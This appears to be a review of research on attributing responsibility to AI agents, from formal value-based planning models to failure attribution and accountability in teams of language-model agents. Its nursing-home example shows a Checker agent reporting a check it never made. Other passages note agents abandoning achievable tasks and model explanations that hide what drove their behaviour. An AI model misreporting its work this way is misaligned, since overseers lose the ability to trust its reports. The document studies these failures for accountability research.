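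They then compare this with regret, an older idea from decision theory. Anna's regret is the difference between what its plan achieved and the best that any plan could have achieved, given what Ben did. Suppose Ben either leaves or stays, and Anna has three plans. Going to the storeroom first lets Anna complete all five tasks if Ben leaves, but none if he stays and blocks the door. The other two plans skip the plants and the bins, and differ only in when Anna cleans the windows, which Ben will lean on later if he stays.

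| Plan | Tasks done if Ben leaves | Tasks done if Ben stays | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom first | 5 | 0 | 3 tasks |
| Windows first | 3 | 3 | 2 tasks |
| Windows last | 3 | 2 | 2 tasks |

Going to the storeroom first risks passive responsibility for three failures, though Anna would have an excuse, because it is the best plan if Ben leaves. Cleaning the windows last risks less passive responsibility, but Anna has no excuse for the dirty windows if Ben stays, since cleaning them first is never worse. Cleaning the windows first is the only plan that minimises both kinds of responsibility.

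Parker and colleagues' main result is that the plans that minimise both kinds are exactly those that minimise the largest regret and are undominated. A plan is undominated if no other plan is at least as good in every case and better in some case. The proof has three parts:

- Passive responsibility and regret come from the same calculation. Both hold Ben's behaviour fixed, compare Anna's plan with the alternatives, and take the worst case.
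- If a plan is undominated, any alternative that does better in one case does worse in another, which gives Anna an excuse. If a plan is dominated, the plan that dominates it supports an accusation that Anna cannot excuse.
- At least one plan always meets both conditions. If a plan that minimises regret is dominated, the plan that dominates it has no greater regret, so Anna can switch to that one. The number of distinct plans is finite, so the switching must end.

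The regret is a list of values rather than a number, which makes it easier to explain. Anna could report that both plans might needlessly leave the plants dry, but one of them would at least get the bins emptied.

The result also applies to the junction, if avoiding a collision ranks above getting across and each car can react to what it sees. The method then selects the strategy of waiting first and crossing only if the other car has already gone. This prevents collisions, but if both cars follow it, neither ever crosses, so they still need a rule about who goes first.

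Minimising the worst regret can also be too cautious. If Ben leaves nine times out of ten, the robot completes 4.5 tasks on average by going to the storeroom first, but the method still selects the plan that completes three. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a plan with a larger worst regret might do much better overall, and suggest that some applications should require only an undominated plan. That seems right when a robot has good records of how people behave.

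### What the checks cost

In 2023, Parker and colleagues outlined how existing planning software could check for passive responsibility. The software would run two copies of the world in parallel, with everyone except the agent acting identically in both. It would then search for a case in which the agent's plan leads to the bad outcome in one copy while a different plan avoids it in the other. Parker and colleagues proved that this check is NP-complete but left a full implementation for later.

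In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) studied how much computation it takes to attribute and anticipate responsibility for a single agent with one value in an unpredictable environment. They found that the kinds of responsibility match types of strategy that computer scientists had already studied for other reasons. For example, an agent risks inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not "best-effort" (another name for undominated).

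In their example, a robot can water a plant in the morning and later in the day, when it might also rain. If the goal is to have the plant watered exactly once, watering it only in the morning is a best-effort strategy. If it then rains, the robot is passively responsible for the plant getting too much water, because it could have left the watering to the rain. But it has an excuse, because if it had relied on rain and the day had stayed dry, the plant would have had no water.

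To check whether a strategy is best-effort, the algorithm first labels each situation by whether reaching the goal from there can be guaranteed, is possible but not guaranteed, or is impossible. It then examines every situation the strategy could lead to. The strategy is best-effort if it always succeeds from situations where success can be guaranteed and could still succeed from those where success is only possible.

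Best-effort strategies always exist. They also avoid ordinary passive responsibility whenever any strategy does, so De Giacomo and colleagues consider inexcusable passive responsibility the most useful kind to check. It also takes the most computation to check. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the strategy, but in the worst case doubly exponentially with the length of the goal formula. To illustrate doubly exponential growth, 2 to the power 2⁵ is about 4 billion, and 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 18 quintillion. Finding a suitable strategy is in the same complexity class. Nobody has yet worked out the complexity for ranked sets of values, which Parker and colleagues leave to future work.

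Attributing responsibility after the event is also difficult because a log records what the environment did, but not what it would have done if the agent had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues hold the agent responsible if it would be responsible under at least one environment strategy that fits the log. This rule could be harsh on Anna. A log might show that Ben blocked the east wing, but not whether he would have followed Anna to the west wing. Anna would then be passively responsible because he might not have followed her.

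### Where the values come from

Parker and colleagues say that how people arrive at values and translate them into logic is "outside the scope of this paper". Value sensitive design offers ways to find out what people value, but the translation also affects the verdict. Suppose the only formula about falls in ALMI's value base forbade the robot to call for help without the person's assent. The robot could then leave an unconscious person on the floor without anticipating any responsibility, because it would have violated nothing in its value base.

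Even the number of formulas matters. If a designer replaces "the floor has been swept" with one formula for the ground floor and another for the upper floor, sweeping counts twice as much as watering the plants.

The model also assumes that all agents share one set of values, though they do not know this about one another. If Ben shares Anna's values and could have emptied the bins himself, he is passively responsible for leaving them full, although nobody would expect a customer to empty them. The model cannot represent the fact that cleaning is Anna's job and not his. Parker and colleagues apply the model only from a single agent's perspective, which hides this problem. The assumption of shared values also fits poorly with the applications they have in mind, where the people around a robot have their own goals.

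Anna also knows the exact starting situation and what every action will do. The 2023 model allowed for uncertainty about the starting situation, but the 2024 model leaves it out for simplicity. The 2024 model also leaves out groups, so if two robots could have prevented a failure only by acting together, neither is passively responsible for it. If Anna bears inexcusable responsibility, the model does not identify the person or company that should answer for it.

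### Agents that judge one another

Agents with different values may need to judge one another's conduct, for instance to decide whom to work with. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) give each agent a theory of the good (moral values and rules) and a theory of the right (ranked ethical principles). The agent works out which actions are possible, which it desires and which are moral. It then selects the actions that satisfy its highest-ranked principles.

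In their demonstration, an agent called Robin Hood wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and has a rule that generosity to the poor is moral. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor person. Robin's highest principle requires an action that is possible, moral and desired, but no action is all three. Giving to Paul satisfies the next principle, so it is the right action.

An agent can use the same process to judge others. Little John gives money to Peter, whom Robin believes to be rich, so Robin judges Little John unethical. Cointe and colleagues call this a blind judgement, because Robin uses only its own beliefs and ethics. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin repeats the judgement using Little John's beliefs, it finds the gift ethical.

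Robin can also judge another agent by that agent's moral rules, as someone might judge a doctor by the medical code. In a fully informed judgement, it uses the other agent's beliefs, desires, rules and principles. This tests only whether agents meet their own standards, so an agent with terrible principles could pass.

Little John's mistaken belief is also an excuse, but he was wrong about the facts, whereas Anna did not know what Ben would do. Parker and colleagues' 2024 model cannot represent Little John's excuse because it assumes that agents know the facts. Cointe and colleagues' model evaluates single actions and does not determine what they caused or whether another agent could have prevented the result. Cointe and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightness and that its principles need more precise definitions.

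In a follow-up, *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use such judgements to build images of one another's ethical behaviour, which guide their cooperation. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier also adapted the process for financial agents that trade assets according to their stakeholders' values.

### Learning what an agent values

Robin needs to know Little John's ethics to make an informed judgement, and Cointe and colleagues leave open how it would find out. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn an agent's values from its behaviour. They start from a list of value names. A neural network first learns what each value means in practice from pairs of action sequences, each labelled with how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. A second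 algorithm then estimates from an agent's choices how much weight the agent gives each value.

They tested the method on simulated firefighters, who weigh professionalism against saving lives regardless of the consequences, and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The learned values correctly predicted which of two action sequences an agent would prefer in more than 99% of the firefighter comparisons and at least 95% of the driving ones.

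The estimated weights were less reliable for the drivers. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry may choose similar routes to one who cares about the environment. The error hardly affects route predictions, but it would matter if an agent used the weights to judge the driver's motives.

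The simulated agents also fitted the method's assumptions, because they chose by adding up weighted values and all meant the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may not share one meaning for each value, and that it is unclear how well the results carry over to real data.

These learned values might supply what Parker and colleagues leave out, but the two models are not yet compatible. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a traveller cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the traveller takes the motorway. If efficiency ranked above sustainability, as it would if the two were in separate sets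 of Anna's value base, the traveller would drive through the city. Parker and colleagues say their model could use other ways of ranking values, but somebody would still have to decide how efficient a route must be for the efficiency formula to count as true.

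## Finding the agent at fault in teams of language models

Formal definitions of responsibility suit agents whose options and strategies are written down. Developers who run teams of language models rarely have such a description. When a team fails, the developers have a log of what each agent wrote and did, and they must use it to work out what to fix.

### How a team divides a task

A language-model agent consists of a model and the ordinary code around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the model's prompts, runs the tools the model requests and feeds back the results. In a team, each agent has its own instructions and tools. Magentic-One, for example, has five agents, including an orchestrator, one that browses the web and one that reads files. They take turns, and each builds on what the others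 have written.

One agent's mistake can therefore spread through steps that look sound. If the web agent copies a figure from the wrong year, the next agent may calculate correctly with it, and the error may only show in the final answer, a hundred steps later. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Broke the System?* that many failures build up from small missteps and a gradual loss of coordination, and have no clear origin in the log.

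### 184 failures and three annotators

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the search for the agent at fault. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 teams on questions that require research and tool use. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and the logs from these teams have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps.

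Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs with one agent, one step and a reason each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if the team failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. In this hypothetical, earlier steps stay the same and later ones are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". They select the earliest decisive mistake. Taken literally, this rule always selects the first mistake in the log, however trivial, because correcting everything from that point on would make the team succeed.

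The annotators, however, were instructed to choose the agent with the most serious mistake if several had erred, and to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the percentages it got right when it also had the correct answer to the team's question:

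| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o find the agent at fault, but on short logs this method was worse than guessing at finding the step. Averaged over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer, the best method for each task found 53.5% of the agents and 14.2% of the steps. The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many logs. Over all the Magentic-One logs, each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer can use that to decide where to start, but it doesn't show what went wrong in a particular case.

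### Better scores in 2026

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on part of Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 identified the agent at fault in 66.7% of short logs and 82.1% of long ones, and the faulty step in 50.8% of short logs and 35.7% of long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra was slightly better at finding the step in short logs (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly better in long ones (39.3%). Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long logs, so the two Claude models' step scores on them differ by a single log.

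Specially trained systems score higher still, though on different data. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) represents a log as two networks, one of steps and one of agents, and trains a model to pass information between them. The model found 81.0% of the agents at fault and 63.3% of the faulty steps in the TracerTraj collection. The next best system, *StepFinder* (2026), found 52.7% of the steps, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with no special training, found 32.7%.

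However, high scores can come from regularities in the data. Researchers often make labelled failures by inserting an error into a successful run, and the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that, in one such set of logs, choosing the last step that contained any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a similar shortcut in logs of customer-service agents. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while the task was still achievable. An omission has no step that ruins the task, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up. When they re-ran the failures, only 66 of 596 had a step after which success was no longer possible.

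Experts also disagree about which steps are faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently mark every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, 56.1% were marked by only one and 16.2% by all three. Some disagreements came from different views of how to do the task. For example, if a team of models searches the web for something it could have computed, one specialist may consider this a mistake and another a reasonable choice.

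In and colleagues conclude that models scored poorly mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. They asked models to rank suspect steps and compared the rankings with the specialists'. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs, against 0.13 for a random ranking. Models therefore find many of the steps that specialists suspect, but 0.44 is too low for the benchmarks to be the whole explanation.

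### Running the failure again

Replay runs the counterfactual test as an experiment and needs no labels. An investigator restores the situation just before a step, changes the action, lets the agent continue, and sees whether it now succeeds.

Canale and Soulis (2026) used replay in *ReplayRCA* to score how well 13 models diagnosed failures. The failures came from single agents doing back-office work for a simulated shop, such as paying refunds. Each model read the log of a failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The original agent then continued from the replacement action five times. Canale and Soulis also let it continue five times from its original action, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help.

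The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points over 62 failures, although none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of agreement with the other models' most common choice of step, but ranked only eighth at repairing runs.

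In one of these runs, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries and then sent a faulty email:

| Proposed change | Models | Successes after the change | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | Nine, including Grok 4.7 | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
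| Pay a different refund at step 42 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

Two steps, nine steps apart, were both good places to intervene, so even a successful repair doesn't identify the one step where the run went wrong.

Replay is harder with teams because, as Xia and colleagues point out, changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate, so the verdict may vary between attempts. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the more basic objection that such methods measure what altered teams would do instead of what each agent contributed to the actual run. That is a problem for dividing credit, but someone who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

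### Two mistakes and one wrong order

Suppose a nursing home uses a team of agents to order a resident's heart tablets for the next 30 days. The resident takes two a day, so the team should order 60.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coordinator | Assigns the work, and tells Checker to compare the dose with the current prescription |
| 1 | Records | Opens last year's prescription and reports one tablet a day |
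| 2 | Calculator | Multiplies 30 by 1 and reports 30 tablets |
| 3 | Checker | Reports that the dose is correct without opening the prescription |
| 4 | Coordinator | Orders 30 tablets |

Records and Checker both made mistakes, and both mistakes are decisive because correcting either one would have led to the right order. The benchmark's definition attributes the whole failure to Records because its decisive mistake came first. An annotator looking for the most serious mistake might choose Checker instead, because it reported a check that it never made.

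*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets the agent at a chosen step decide again, instead of supplying a correct action, and then reruns all the later steps. Suppose that when they decide again, Records opens the wrong prescription 10% of the time, Checker skips the check 60% of the time, and the other agents make no mistakes. The team then fails 6% of the time when rerun from step 1, 60% of the time from step 2 or step 3, and always from step 4.

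Restarting from step 2 helps even though Calculator did nothing wrong, because it gives Checker another chance. To avoid blaming Calculator, Shah selects the latest step where a new decision still makes a difference. That is step 3, so Shah identifies Checker as the agent at fault.

Neither method can divide responsibility between two agents, so Shah also calculates Shapley values, which average what each mistake adds to the risk. The risk of failure is 0.06 if both agents decide again, 0.6 if only Records' mistake stays, 0.1 if only Checker's stays, and 1 if both stay:

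```
Records: ½ × [(0.6 − 0.06) + (1 − 0.1)] = 0.72
Checker: ½ × [(0.1 − 0.06) + (1 − 0.6)] = 0.22
```

Checker's share is small because it skips the check so often that skipping it once more added little risk. If it skipped the check even more often, its share would be even smaller. This may be useful for predicting failures, but it is hardly a fair way to divide responsibility. If we instead compare the agents with ones that do their jobs properly, as Mu and Najib did with the cars at the icy junction, each has a share of ½. The choice of comparison matters less when the agents are equally reliable. In one such simulated case, Shah's program gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45.

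Other researchers have applied Shapley values to teams of language models. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses them to divide responsibility for failures. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses them to turn a team's score into a reward for each agent, which is negative if the agent made the result worse.

Suppose the Coordinator had also sent the order to a pharmacy that had closed. No single correction would then have got the tablets to the resident. For joint failures, *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This definition works if failure comes in degrees, but here no correction on its own would have reduced the failure.

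### Asking the agents what happened

Correctly identifying Checker as the agent at fault leaves open why it skipped the check and what should happen next. Cranefield and Oren rely on existing research to find the responsible agent and consider what should follow. They want agents that can take part in accountability by giving and demanding accounts.

They divide the process into three phases, taken from Schillemans's summary of research on human institutions. In the information phase, an agent reports on what it did. In the debate phase, the other party questions the report, and the agent explains or defends its conduct. In the judgement phase, the other party decides whether the conduct was acceptable and what to do about it. This could mean imposing a sanction, putting the failure right, compensating whoever suffered from it, or changing the system so that the failure doesn't happen again.

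The main example is an imaginary earthquake, after which several countries send robots and drones to work under a human operator. A robot carrying supplies gives way to one rescuing casualties, takes another route, and meets an obstacle not on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the wounded get much worse.

The operator asks the supply robot why it didn't take the direct route, then the rescue robot why it was in the way. Both answers are satisfactory. The operator then asks why the supply robot didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator reduces the limit to one hour, tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance, and sends a large drone with the supplies.

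The next day a mapping drone crashes because its battery check did not account for the cold. A few days later several more drones stop working for lack of maintenance. The operator's supervisor finds that the operator should have consulted a technician before postponing the maintenance, and makes this mandatory.

No robot broke a rule in the first incident, but someone labelling it for Who&When would still have had to name a robot as responsible. The operator instead found a bad rule by asking questions. The later incident shows that fixing one failure can cause the next, and that the person who demands an explanation may soon have to explain their own actions.

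### What agents would need to learn

The robots in this story can do several things that Cranefield and Oren regard as open research problems. Before and during a task, an agent would have to decide what to record in case someone asks about it later. A useful record, which they call a trace, includes the situation at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons, and the results. Too little detail makes the record useless, while too much can expose information about other people's tasks. According to Canale and Soulis, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) showed that full execution traces also make attribution more accurate.

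The agent would then have to turn the trace into an answer its listener can use. A human operator can't read thousands of lines, so the agent has to summarise them and then answer follow-up "why" and "what if" questions. Baldoni and colleagues have built agents that report sequences of events to one another, but Cranefield and Oren think agents from different organisations, with different knowledge and rules, will also need open-ended debate.

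An agent that demands explanations from others has to decide when doing so is worthwhile. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint just because 20 was possible. If the trip takes 31 minutes, asking for an explanation may not be worth the effort, unless the passenger missed an expensive flight. The agent needs a standard for good enough performance and some idea of best practice, so that others can't excuse every failure as bad luck.

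Remedies must also be chosen with care. Cranefield and Oren note that human organisations often respond to one person's failure with more paperwork for everyone, and software agents could do the same. In their story, every drone had to adopt the new battery check, though perhaps only those from warm countries needed it.

They suggest that language models could advise on debates, judgements and remedies, since their training texts contain many examples of people holding one another to account. But they add that researchers would first have to find out how well models give such advice and how often they make things up.

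### Is an agent's account evidence?

If the manager asks Checker why it approved the dose, it will give a fluent answer, but there are good reasons not to take that answer as proof. Language models' explanations can leave out what determined their behaviour, as the experiments on moral reasoning showed. Unless the harness has saved more than the log, the model must also reconstruct its reasons from the log, much as an outsider would. Its answer may also change if it is asked again. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step both times in only 74% of them.

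Zheng and colleagues found that the internal activity of small models may also contain information that is missing from their answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the faulty step from a model's internal activity. On short logs, probes found 47.6% of the labelled steps from the activity of Qwen 7B, while the model's own answers found at most 14.3%. Because the probes were trained on labelled logs, they could have learned the annotators' habits, such as where in a log annotators tend to place the error. Zheng and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they describe the model as one that "knows-but-won't-say".

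People's accounts of their own conduct are often incomplete or self-serving, but courts and employers still find them useful because they can check them. An agent's account is in some ways easier to check. If Checker says it couldn't open the prescription, the manager can look for a failed attempt in the log. If it says the Coordinator's instructions were unclear, a developer can rewrite them and rerun the step many times. The account then provides hypotheses, and the log and the replay provide the evidence. In a system without logs or replay, an agent's account should count for very little.

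Cranefield and Oren's history of accountability similarly distinguishes justifying conduct to an assembly from having it audited. Officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to an assembly ten times a year, which rewarded persuasive speakers. Auditors compared a steward's accounts with clear standards. Because language models are good at persuasion, auditing their conduct is safer than relying on their justifications.

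### Can anyone sanction a program?

Cranefield and Oren expect sanctions to work on rational software agents. An agent trying to avoid a penalty will prioritise the tasks it may have to answer for. The agent does not need to suffer for this to work, as long as it includes the penalty in its calculations, as Mu and Najib's cars do. Cranefield and Oren also hope that such agents could avoid becoming overcautious, as people tend to when they expect to be questioned.

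Sceptics see this as adjustment rather than punishment. Checker has no money or reputation of its own to lose. A reprimand from the nursing home affects its next task only if someone stores the reprimand in the agent's instructions or retrains the model. The company can also delete Checker and start an identical copy under another name. If a penalty depends on how convincing an agent's account is, training may improve its excuses without improving its checks.

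Both sides can agree on much of what to do. Taking away Checker's authority to approve orders protects the residents whether or not the program minds losing it, and so does requiring every approval to quote the current prescription. Accountability can therefore improve a team of programs even if none of them can deserve a sanction. But if the resident runs out of tablets after 15 days and becomes ill, a person or a company has to pay compensation, and neither the log nor Checker's account of it determines which one.
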